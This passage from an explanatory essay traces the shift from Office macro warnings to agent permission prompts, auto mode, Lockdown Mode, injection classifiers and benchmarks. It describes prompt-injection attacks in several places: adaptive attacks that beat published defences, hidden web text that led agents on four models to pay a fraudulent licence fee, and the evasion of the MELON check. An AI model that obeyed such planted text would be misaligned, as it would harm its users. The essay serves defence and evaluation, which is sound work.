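Many defences for agents ask the user when software cannot decide. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a person supervises any agent that has all three dangerous properties, and several systems that track sources ask the user before a risky step. Office handled macros this way for about 25 years. Attackers learned how to get users to say yes, and in 2022 Microsoft stopped asking about macros in files from the internet and began blocking them by default.

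### Warning boxes and security levels

Word 97 displayed a warning when someone opened a document that contained macros. The user could disable the macros, enable them, or leave the document closed. The warning appeared even when the macros were harmless, because Word could not distinguish them from viruses. The user could also tick a box to turn off the warning permanently.

Office 2000 added security levels. At the high level, Office ran only macros with a digital signature from someone the user trusted, and disabled the rest without asking. At the medium level it asked the user, and at the low level it ran everything. The Melissa virus lowered this setting on the machines it infected. An organization with unsigned macros of its own had to sign them or choose a lower level, which then applied to strangers' documents too.

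Office 2007 replaced the macro security levels with a bar above the document, which displayed a notice that Office had disabled the macros. From Office 2010, the bar had a button labelled "Enable Content". One click ran the macros in that file, and from then on Office ran them without prompting.

Attackers began to put instructions in their documents on which button to press. According to Sophos' *That didn't last*, these documents often had an arrow pointing at the button and a believable reason for clicking it. A common pretext was that the reader had to enable the content to see the document. The user saw Office's warning and the attacker's explanation in the same window.

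Macro malware faded in the early 2000s but was common again by 2016. Trend Micro's *Microsoft Rolls Out Office 2016 With Anti-macro Malware Feature* (2016) names Dridex, which steals bank logins, and Locky, which encrypts files for ransom. It also notes that Office had disabled macros by default since the 2003 version. That default did not protect users who followed an attacker's advice to reverse it, which took one click.

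### Administrator controls in Office 2016

In March 2016 Microsoft let administrators block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet, and users could not override the block from inside the document. The company's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reports that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros. That figure counts detections by Microsoft's email protection service, many of which would not have led to an infection.

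In the announcement, an imaginary employee named James opens a Word file from a criminal. Word opens the file in Protected View, where macros cannot run. A message at the top of the document says to leave Protected View to see the contents, and James does. Word then shows a notice that his administrator has blocked the macros, with no button to enable them. James becomes suspicious and calls the IT department.

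James falls for the first trick, but the block still protects him. A year earlier, Microsoft had written that people were so used to clicking the bar that they felt able to judge the risk themselves (quoted in CyberCureME's *Now Microsoft Office 2016 can block macro malware attacks*). The new message was meant to stand out because James would rarely see it.

The control was off unless an administrator turned it on. Sophos' *Office macro security* points out that this was awkward for small businesses and home users, who often have no administrator. Most of them still had the button for another six years.

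### The 2022 block

Macros were still one of the main ways attackers got into companies in early 2022. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites a report by the security firm Expel, in which 82% of the intrusions that looked like preparation for ransomware began with either a Word file containing macros or a zipped JavaScript file.

| Date | What Microsoft did |
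|---|---|
| October 2021 | Announced that Excel 4.0 macros would be off by default |
| February 2022 | Announced that Office would block the newer kind of macro in files from the internet |
| 12 April 2022 | Began releasing the block to users of preview versions |
| 7 July 2022 | Told customers that it was withdrawing the block from the main version |
| 27 July 2022 | Began releasing it again |
| October 2022 to January 2023 | Extended it to companies that take updates more slowly |

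Microsoft gave only "feedback" as its reason for withdrawing the block in July, in a notice reproduced in BornCity's *Microsoft does not want to block macros in Office by default* (2022). The block covers only Office for Windows, and Microsoft did not extend it to Project, its planning program, until August 2024.

Someone who opens a document with macros from the internet now sees a banner headed "Security Risk". The banner has a "Learn More" button that leads to an explanation, but no button to enable the macros. To run them, the user has to close the file, open its properties in Windows and tick "Unblock", which removes the Mark of the Web. An attacker can still ask the user to do this, but the instructions are longer and stranger than "click the yellow bar".

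Before blocking anything, Office goes through a series of checks, according to Microsoft:

1. If the file is in a folder that the administrator or user has designated as a Trusted Location, its macros run.
2. If the macros have a signature from a publisher that the computer trusts, they run.
3. If the administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user clicked "Enable Content" for this file before the change, its macros run.
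5. Otherwise, Office blocks macros in a file from the internet.

The fourth check kept old documents working, but if a user had once enabled a hostile file, its macros would run again the next time it was opened.

An administrator who needs exceptions can use the first two checks or tell Windows to trust a whole location.

| Need | Exception | What else it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| A program sends reports with macros every week | Save them in a Trusted Location | Macros in any other file that reaches that folder |
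| A department shares spreadsheets on a company server | Add the server to the trusted sites | Macros from anyone who can save files there, and extra permissions for the site outside Office |
| A supplier writes the macros | Trust the supplier's signature | Everything signed with the same certificate, in other Windows programs too |

Microsoft recommends signatures where possible. If a company's server is a trusted site, an attacker who can save a file there can get that file trusted, but would have to steal the supplier's signing key to sign it as the supplier.

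### What attackers used instead

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that the number of email campaigns (groups of related messages from one attacker) with macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. For the newer kind of macro, Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022.

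Most users did not yet have the block in June 2022, but attackers had read the announcements and were changing their methods in advance. That month Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2022) warned organisations about the new tactics. The early decline therefore shows that attackers expected the block to work, and later figures show its effect more directly. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) counted nearly 700 campaigns with the newer macros in 2021 and almost as many with Excel 4.0 macros. The combined total fell by nearly 66% in 2022, and macros had almost vanished by early 2023. IBM's own spam collection contained 93% fewer messages carrying documents with the newer macros in 2023 than in 2022.

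These counts depend on a few large groups. The count of Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware sent more mail that month. But two companies with separate data saw the same collapse, which a pause by a single group would not explain.

Over the nine months to June 2022, campaigns using disk images, archives or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Shortcut campaigns alone rose by 1,675%, presumably from a small starting number.

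| Replacement | How it avoided the block | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Disk images and archives | Files inside often had no Mark of the Web | Declined after Microsoft's fix of November 2022 |
| Shortcut files | A shortcut can start a program with commands the attacker chose, so no macro is needed | Peaked in June and September 2022 |
| HTML attachments | A script in the page assembles the hostile file on the victim's computer, after the mail scanner has checked the message | Rose from June to October 2022 and again in February 2023 |
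| OneNote files | Microsoft's note-taking program allowed files with scripts inside a page of notes | Appeared in December 2022, with more than 120 campaigns within months |

The dates for shortcuts and HTML attachments come from SC Media, and the OneNote count comes from Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* (2023). OneNote's popularity with attackers was also brief. In spring 2023 Microsoft blocked it from opening embedded files of the most dangerous types.

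From 2024, many criminals stopped using documents and instead asked victims to run the attack themselves. In a method called ClickFix, a web page displays a fake error or a fake check that the visitor is human. A script on the page copies a command to the clipboard, and the page tells the visitor to open a Windows command box, paste and press Enter. The Mark of the Web does not help because the victim has not opened a downloaded file.

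The block worked as Microsoft intended. Macros had been a dependable way into companies for years, and Proofpoint found in 2023 that no single technique had replaced them. Attackers had to keep testing new methods, and each one gave Microsoft something specific to fix. These figures don't count infected computers, though, so they don't show how much total harm fell. The block also depends on the mark. On 13 October 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw that attackers were already using to get files past the mark's protections, according to @IT's *26H2初の月例更新で何が変わる* (2026).

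### Why the default took so long to change

Administrators had been able to block these macros since 2016, but the change was delayed because companies relied on them. Finance departments used macros for monthly reports, and software suppliers shipped documents that depended on them. Microsoft tells administrators to find out which departments use macros and to contact the suppliers who write them before the change arrives. A company that skipped this step might not discover a forgotten macro until something that depended on it, such as a payroll spreadsheet, stopped working.

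Microsoft took even longer to block ActiveX controls, the programs that had worried Felten in the 1990s. Office documents can contain them too, and until recently Office asked the user before running one. Patel (2025), in *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365*, announced that Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio for Windows would disable all of them by default from April 2025. Office 2024 had made the change the previous October. Users can turn the controls back on in the settings, but this also enables them in documents other than the one that needed them.

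VBScript, the language of the ILOVEYOU worm, is still part of Windows, although Microsoft announced its retirement in 2023. Microsoft (2025) says it will turn VBScript off by default from about 2026 or 2027 and remove it at some later date. Microsoft itself depends on the language. For years administrators have activated Windows with a VBScript program called slmgr.vbs, and IlSoftware.it's *Windows dice addio a slmgr.vbs* reports that the company was still moving them to a replacement in September 2026.

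In all three cases, Microsoft could have protected most people early by switching off a feature they never used. It waited because it could not easily tell them apart from the minority who needed it for their work.

### How people respond to warnings

The best measurements do not support the broad claim that warnings are useless, which security specialists often infer from the history of macros. TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, for example, quotes Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative as saying that history shows users will click on any warning.

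In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published *Alice in Warningland*, a study of more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox during normal browsing. People obeyed most malware and phishing warnings, continuing past about a tenth of Firefox's and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, compared with about a third of Firefox's.

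A certificate warning appears when a browser cannot confirm that a site is what it claims to be. In 2013 the usual cause was a site owner's mistake, such as an expired certificate, so people had learned that continuing was normally safe. Firefox saved a user's exception for a site, while Chrome asked again on later visits. Chrome's users therefore saw more false alarms, which may explain part of the difference between the two browsers.

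The "Enable Content" bar was closer to the certificate warning. If a clerk opens 200 spreadsheets with macros in a year and one is hostile, clicking the button every time is correct 199 times. Spending 30 seconds on each file would take 100 minutes a year, and the clerk would probably still miss the hostile one, because the bar shows the same information for every file. Clicking without reading is a reasonable response to such a warning, and attackers exploited it.

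Repetition also makes people pay less attention to a warning's appearance. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings and reported in 2015 that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply by the second viewing. In their later three-week experiment with phone warnings, people obeyed the warnings less over time, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Varying the design helps people notice a warning but gives them no more information for deciding what to do.

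In 2015, Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, making the button for going back prominent and putting the option to proceed behind an extra click. Many more users turned back, although the researchers acknowledged that users still did not understand the warning well. Like the 2022 macro block, the redesign worked mainly by making the safe choice easier.

### Approvals in Claude Code

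The agent counterpart of "Enable Content" is the permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and calls the tendency to stop paying close attention "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

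Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The clerk with 200 spreadsheets would be right to approve 99.5% of them. The relevant figure is how often people refuse dangerous commands, and Anthropic funded an experiment to measure it.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model decides whether each action may go ahead.

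| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automatic check.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits the research on repeated warnings, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start.

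Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, and it benefits when its agent can work for hours without stopping. The testers also had little to lose. A programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, so 13.6% is probably too low for some real users. On the other hand, the command was plainly dangerous and came with no excuse, while an attacker would choose one that looked like part of the job.

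Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety checks had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because another model did the grading and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

Many users had already stopped answering prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Word 97 also let users turn off its prompts, with a tick box. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working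 systems themselves.

Like Microsoft in 2022, Anthropic stopped relying on the user's click. Microsoft replaced the click with a fixed rule, but Anthropic replaced it with the judgement of a model, which missed 11% of the planted commands.

### Few approvals or strict ones

A stricter system asks more often, so users pay less attention to each question. SOPGuard averaged 0.22 approvals per task and SPIDES averaged 1.84, so an agent that completes 20 tasks a day would ask about four questions a day with SOPGuard and about 37 with SPIDES. SPIDES covers many more dangers, but only if the user keeps reading the questions carefully.

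People do read some requests. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The figure shows that users considered the plans, but it is weak evidence of how well they spot attacks, since they may have wanted a different design. A plan appears once, and it concerns something the user cares about and knows how to judge.

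An operator can make a security question more like that. Ana, the bookkeeper with the printer's invoice, could get either of two requests:

- "The agent wants to use the payment tool. Allow?"
- "Pay Harrow Print 1,240 to an account that is not in your records? The account number came from an email."

Ana will see the first request for every payment and will soon approve it out of habit. If the software pays known accounts without asking, she will see the second request only when a supplier's account is new. The second request also shows her what to check.

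The surrounding software has to write that message. If the model writes it, text planted in the invoice can influence the wording, and the agent might tell Ana that Harrow has changed banks and that she should approve. Attackers put their arrows inside the Word document because they could not change Office's own warning. With an agent, they may be able to put a false explanation in the chat, where Ana expects to find help.

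Questions also need to be rare enough that most are worth asking. If the software can identify an action as never part of the job, it should refuse without asking Ana, and if the action is easy to undo, it can often go ahead. That leaves the consequential cases where she has information the software lacks, such as whether she has spoken to the supplier.

### Products that block first

The simplest block-by-default assistant can only read and answer. Firefox's AI Mode and Brave's Leo worked this way when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested them. The user loses the agent's ability to act but no longer has to supervise it.

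Some vendors restrict agents by type of website. When Anthropic released Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it blocked the agent from financial sites, adult sites and sites with pirated material. That October, OpenAI made the agent in its Atlas browser pause on sensitive sites such as banks unless the user was watching.

A list of blocked categories, like any blocklist, can leave out something that matters. An agent that can't open the user's bank may still be able to open their webmail, where the bank may send a password reset link. Webmail is also among the sites that people most want an agent to use. An operator who blocks banks should therefore also block the mailbox, or at least messages with login codes and reset links.

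OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts actions more broadly, by switching off or limiting the features through which a misled ChatGPT could send data out. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

| Feature switched off or limited | How planted text might have used it |
|---|---|
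| Live web browsing | Opening an attacker's address that contains private data |
| Images in answers | Loading an image from such an address |
| Agent Mode and Deep Research, which work through many web pages | Visiting an attacker's site or filling in its forms |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | Sending data from a small program |
| Live connections to other services | Writing data somewhere the attacker can read |
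| File downloads | Producing a file that contacts the attacker when the user opens it |

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. Requests for these copies stay inside OpenAI's network, so the owner of the original page never sees them and cannot learn anything from the address. A stored page may still contain planted instructions that change an answer, but Lockdown Mode stops the answer from leaving by these routes.

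OpenAI describes these limits as deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces them regardless of what the model decides. Willison thinks this is the right approach, because an attacker cannot get past a fixed rule by persuading the model. He adds that Lockdown Mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined data thief. OpenAI comes close to admitting this in its announcement, which acknowledges that the industry's defences do not yet fully address some risks of network features. The company now labels those features "Elevated Risk".

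The label appears where someone turns a feature on, such as the setting that gives OpenAI's coding agent internet access. The user sees it while making a single decision, so they should be less likely to start ignoring it than a prompt that appears before every command. But the feature can stay on for months, after the user has forgotten the label.

Administrators can choose which apps, and which actions in them, remain available in Lockdown Mode. These exceptions resemble Office's Trusted Locations, and each needs the same scrutiny. An app that can only search a calendar gives the agent another source of input. If the app can also send invitations, planted text could make the agent send data to a stranger by adding the stranger to the guest list and putting the data in the description.

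OpenAI says most people do not need Lockdown Mode, and it is off by default. Office was at a similar stage in 2016, when administrators could block macros, but users elsewhere could still enable them with a click. Microsoft changed the default six years later. OpenAI and its competitors have a harder choice, because Lockdown Mode removes Agent Mode, while blocking macros left Word intact for nearly everyone.

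### Switching off actions instead of reading

Most people could do without macros because they could still use the letter or spreadsheet. An agent usually has to read untrusted text to do its job, so an operator who wants a similar block has to disable actions instead, chosen according to the task.

| Task | What the agent has to read | What the operator can switch off | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
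| Summarise the morning's mail | Mail from anyone | Sending, opening links, loading images | A misleading summary |
| Draft replies to customers | Customers' mail and the price list | Sending without a person's approval | A draft that reveals too much, if nobody reads it |
| Compare prices for a new printer | Any shop or review site | Logins, purchases, access to private files | A bad recommendation |
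| Pay suppliers | Invoices and company records | Payments to accounts outside the records | A wrong amount, unless the software checks it against the order |

Attackers are likely to turn to the last column next. Even an assistant that can only answer questions can tell its user to phone a false support number or paste a command into Windows. People already follow such instructions from unfamiliar web pages in ClickFix attacks, and they may be more willing to follow them from an assistant they use every day. A vendor can reduce this risk by having the software mark or omit any phone number, command or web address that came from a stranger's text.

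A strict default must also allow ordinary work. Microsoft withdrew its block for three weeks after complaints, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions ran with the checks off. If an operator blocks every outgoing message, employees with urgent mail may move to an agent with no limits. A narrow exception, such as allowing mail to addresses already in the company's customer list, would let them work and still stop an attacker from having mail sent to a new address.

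Microsoft's customers had trouble finding out which macros and ActiveX controls their staff depended on. An agent's operator can more easily find out which actions the agent uses, because the surrounding software can log every tool call. The operator can let the agent work on low-risk tasks for a month, list the actions it used, and switch off the rest before giving it access to private data. If someone later needs a disabled action, the operator can allow it for that task alone and set an expiry date for the permission.

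## Scanning for attacks and testing whether a defence holds

An operator who has limited an agent's actions will usually also want software that detects attacks, and evidence that both the limits and the software work. Antivirus firms had to work out how to detect attacks from the late 1980s. Browser makers made good progress on testing defences by attacking their own products, and agent developers have begun to do the same.

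### Signatures

Early antivirus programs compared each file with a list of signatures, which are short pieces of code taken from known viruses. The names of a macro virus's macros could also be used as signatures. The Concept virus, for example, always added a macro called AAAZAO. Signatures cause few false alarms, and a scanner can check thousands of them quickly. But the vendor needs a sample of a virus before it can write a signature for it, so signatures don't protect the first victims of a new virus.

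Macro viruses were also easy to change. The code travelled inside the document in a form that Word could display, so anyone who received a copy could edit it and send out a variant. Some viruses changed themselves, such as Class, a family of Word viruses from the late 1990s that inserted random comments between the lines of its code each time it spread. Scanner makers learned to strip out comments before comparing code with known viruses. They also wrote rules to detect suspicious behaviour, such as a macro copying itself into Word's global template. These rules caught some new viruses but also flagged some legitimate macros.

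The American computer scientist Fred Cohen had foreseen this. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes a virus that adds meaningless statements to each copy of itself, and shows that a small change can defeat a fixed signature. For example, if a scanner refuses any program whose first line is 1234567, the attacker can change the line to 123456.

Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus without error. Given a supposedly perfect detector, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". The detector would be wrong either way, because the program does nothing if the result is "virus" and spreads if the result is "not a virus".

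The proof still allows a scanner to detect a particular virus, or to catch every virus if false alarms are acceptable, since a scanner that rejects every program misses nothing. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that developers should aim for methods that work well in practice. Antivirus software has been useful for decades despite such errors.

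### How browser makers attack their own code

Browser makers began looking for flaws themselves rather than waiting for criminals to reveal them. One method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input and watching for crashes. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters had crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities they tried. Browser fuzzers produce damaged images, pages and scripts instead. Better ones keep any input that reaches untested code and modify it further.

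When an input crashes the browser, the fuzzing software reduces it to the smallest file that still causes the crash. A developer can open that file, see the crash, repair the code and open the file again to check the repair. The developers then add the file to a collection that they run against every later version, so they will notice if someone reintroduces the flaw.

Browser makers also pay outsiders to report flaws. Netscape offered rewards in 1995, Mozilla began its programme in 2004, and Google followed for Chromium in 2010. A repair protects only the users who install it, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw and use it against those who have not. Chrome has therefore installed updates in the background since its release in 2008.

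Scans are still finding new flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, on a year of searching Firefox for bugs with successive Claude models. Each round left fewer and subtler bugs, but the newest model still roughly doubled the results of the one before. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic on this, so he is not a neutral judge of the model. Even so, attackers can no longer use the bugs Mozilla has fixed, however good the next tool is.

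### Classifiers that look for planted instructions

For AI agents, the equivalent of a virus scanner is usually a classifier, a small model that reads a text before the main model does and scores how closely it resembles an injection. Developers train the classifier on ordinary prompts and known attacks. If the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the text or raises an alarm. A classifier can recognise a reworded attack that a list of known attack phrases would miss.

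The classifier's threshold matters because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails a day, one of which is an attack, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of genuine mail. The operator will get about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real one. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

Cohen's proof does not apply directly here, because a developer can run a text through a particular model and see what happens. Scanning is still difficult because a harmless-looking sentence may be hostile only in context. For example, a note that staff must delete a temporary file after moving a meeting may be a company's real policy or an attacker's invention, and the classifier receives the same words in both cases.

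### How researchers measure attack success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. Its meaning depends on what counts as a success and what counts as a try.

In AgentDojo, the benchmark that the FIDES researchers used, each test pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. The original 2024 version had 629 such pairs. The agent might have to pay a bill that contains a planted instruction to send money elsewhere. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. The benchmark also records how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refuses everything would have a perfect security score.

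WASP, which Ivan Evtimov and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, tests agents on working copies of GitLab and Reddit. The attacker can only do what any user of those sites can, such as post a comment or open a bug report. WASP measures how often the agent starts to follow the planted instruction and, separately, how often it achieves the attacker's goal. Agents started to follow simple handwritten instructions in up to 86% of cases but usually failed to achieve the attacker's goal, which the researchers called "security by incompetence". A buyer who saw only the rate of completed attacks might think the agent was resistant, but a more capable model could be just as easy to mislead and better at completing the attack.

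Both benchmarks come with ready-made attacks that a developer can easily run against each new defence, but a good result may mean only that the defence works against those attacks.

### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods fitted to each, to see what the original tests had missed. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

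Their automated attacks work in a loop much like fuzzing. A program proposes several wordings, runs them against the defended model, scores the results and uses the best to produce the next batch. In one version, another language model rewrites the most successful wordings. In a second, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model on the scores. A third uses the target model's internal calculations. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

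| Type of defence | Defences | Result of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching (repeating the user's request after the untrusted text) | Above 95% for both |
| Wording of the prompt, against jailbreaks | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Every StruQ case tested; 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Training on known attacks, against jailbreaks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
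| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks with a hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task; 76% to 95% for MELON |

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The two rows on jailbreaks therefore matter less to someone protecting an agent, but the methods of attack were the same.

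The contrast with fixed attacks was largest on AgentDojo. The benchmark's own attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences, and 2% against MetaSecAlign, one of Meta's models trained to separate instructions from data. In many of the successful attacks, the planted text presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request did not help, because the agent still treated the attacker's goal as part of that request.

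Tests of MELON show how knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time asking it only to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as coming from the planted text rather than the user. An attacking program that had no description of MELON found wordings that worked in 76% of cases. When the testers gave it a description, it wrote instructions that applied only outside a summary, and the rate rose to 95%.

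The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing and, for the classifiers, gave the attacking program the classifier's score after each try. An attacker on a live product may see only whether the attack worked. The team also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the table does not rank them. However, the human contestants had limited information and still succeeded in every scenario the team examined. On a selected group of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in 100%, and the automated search in 69%.

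Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, and they conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust. Researchers can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. None of the 12 defences used ordinary software to refuse actions, as FIDES and CaMeL do, so the results are not evidence against those two systems.

### Three defences with nearly the same score

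A rate measured on fixed attacks is a poor guide to how an agent will do against an attacker who can try again. Suppose a vendor tests three agents with the same 1,000 known attacks.

- With agent A, success is pure luck. Any wording works 1% of the time, so about ten attacks succeed.
- With agent B, ten particular wordings work every time and the other 990 never do.
- Agent C is agent B after its vendor has trained it to ignore those ten wordings.

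| | Rate on the fixed test | One message from an attacker who has tested in private |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 1% |
| Agent B | 1% | 100% |
| Agent C | 0% | Unknown |

Private testing is useless against agent A, because a wording that worked once did so by chance. The attacker has to send many messages, and 100 of them give a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker with a copy of agent B and the same list needs about 90 private tries on average to find a wording that works, and the first message the victim receives will then succeed. Agent C has the best score, but the test does not cover wordings that its vendor has not seen.

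Real models seem to fall between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which one strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The gap at 100 attempts suggests that almost no attacks worked in some scenarios, while in others one succeeded early. An attacker who can choose among many targets will look for the more vulnerable ones.

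### What the vendors report

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The result comes from the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies it). Anthropic had professional attackers test the previous model, Opus 4.8, in 129 web environments kept out of training, and VentureBeat put the hijacking rate at 31% before safeguards engaged. If the two sets are the same, as their size suggests, Opus 5 is a large improvement.

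If no attack succeeds in 129 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has a new idea or months to work on one target.

The table below lists newer results for several companies. The single-attempt Opus figures come from TechFeed, a Japanese news digest, and OpenAI's come from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The last three come from Gray Swan's public tracker, which began in December 2026, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

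| Model | Who published the result | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, on a test developed with Gray Swan | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, on the same test | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Not stated | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | 15 | 94.3% |

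The OpenAI figure is 100% minus a reported robustness of 97.13%. Comparing it with the others requires knowing how many attempts it covers. If it is a single-attack rate, it is much worse than 0.2%, but OpenAI may have used harder attacks.

Anthropic's test covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes helped develop it. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly stopped failing. The replacement was sensible, but it means that this year's failure rate can't be compared with last year's to measure progress.

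Gray Swan's tracker lets a buyer compare companies without relying on each company's own tests. Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, though it has also developed benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model did worst. Open models generally did badly, which matters for an operator who plans to run one on a private server without a large company's additional safeguards.

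Results for the same model also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Quoting the coding result for a browser agent would therefore be misleading.

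The meaning of a success rate also depends on its denominator. In a test of its browser agent, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% of all attempts. The remaining successes, an average of 1.4 per 100 attempts, could be spread over most of the environments or concentrated in a few, and a user would want to know which.

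### A fake licence and 26 models

Tests with live attacks use text that criminals wrote for their own purposes, not for a test. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the web and tried on 26 models.

The first campaign used a website that looked like documentation for a Python library. Its owner filled the page with search terms so that an agent fixing a programming error might find it. The owner claimed, in off-screen text and search-engine metadata, that buying a $3 licence would fix the error. The page accepted cards or cryptocurrency and then produced a fake key. People who opened the site saw the same offer, so it could deceive human programmers too.

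Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit but no real money involved. It paid when run on four models: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The wallet in the page had received real payments, but they were for larger amounts, so they may have come from an earlier fraud and are not evidence that an agent fell for this one.

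The second campaign imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, at a similar web address. Hidden text contained instructions for models to treat the imitation as the official site. Two of the 26 models did so in some conditions. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent also read other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

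Four out of 26 is a share of models, not an attack success rate. Zscaler does not say how many times it ran each model, and a model that refused once might pay on the tenth run. The criminals had also used the same page for every agent. Zscaler sells protection against such pages, but its finding that a crude trap failed on most models and worked on a few with access to money is modest and believable.

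An operator could have protected all 26 models from the first campaign by requiring approval before the agent pays a new recipient. The second campaign is harder to defend against, because the harm was a wrong answer. Supplying a known good address, as Zscaler did, is like Ana's agent taking the account number from company records instead of the invoice.

### Repairing code and retraining a model

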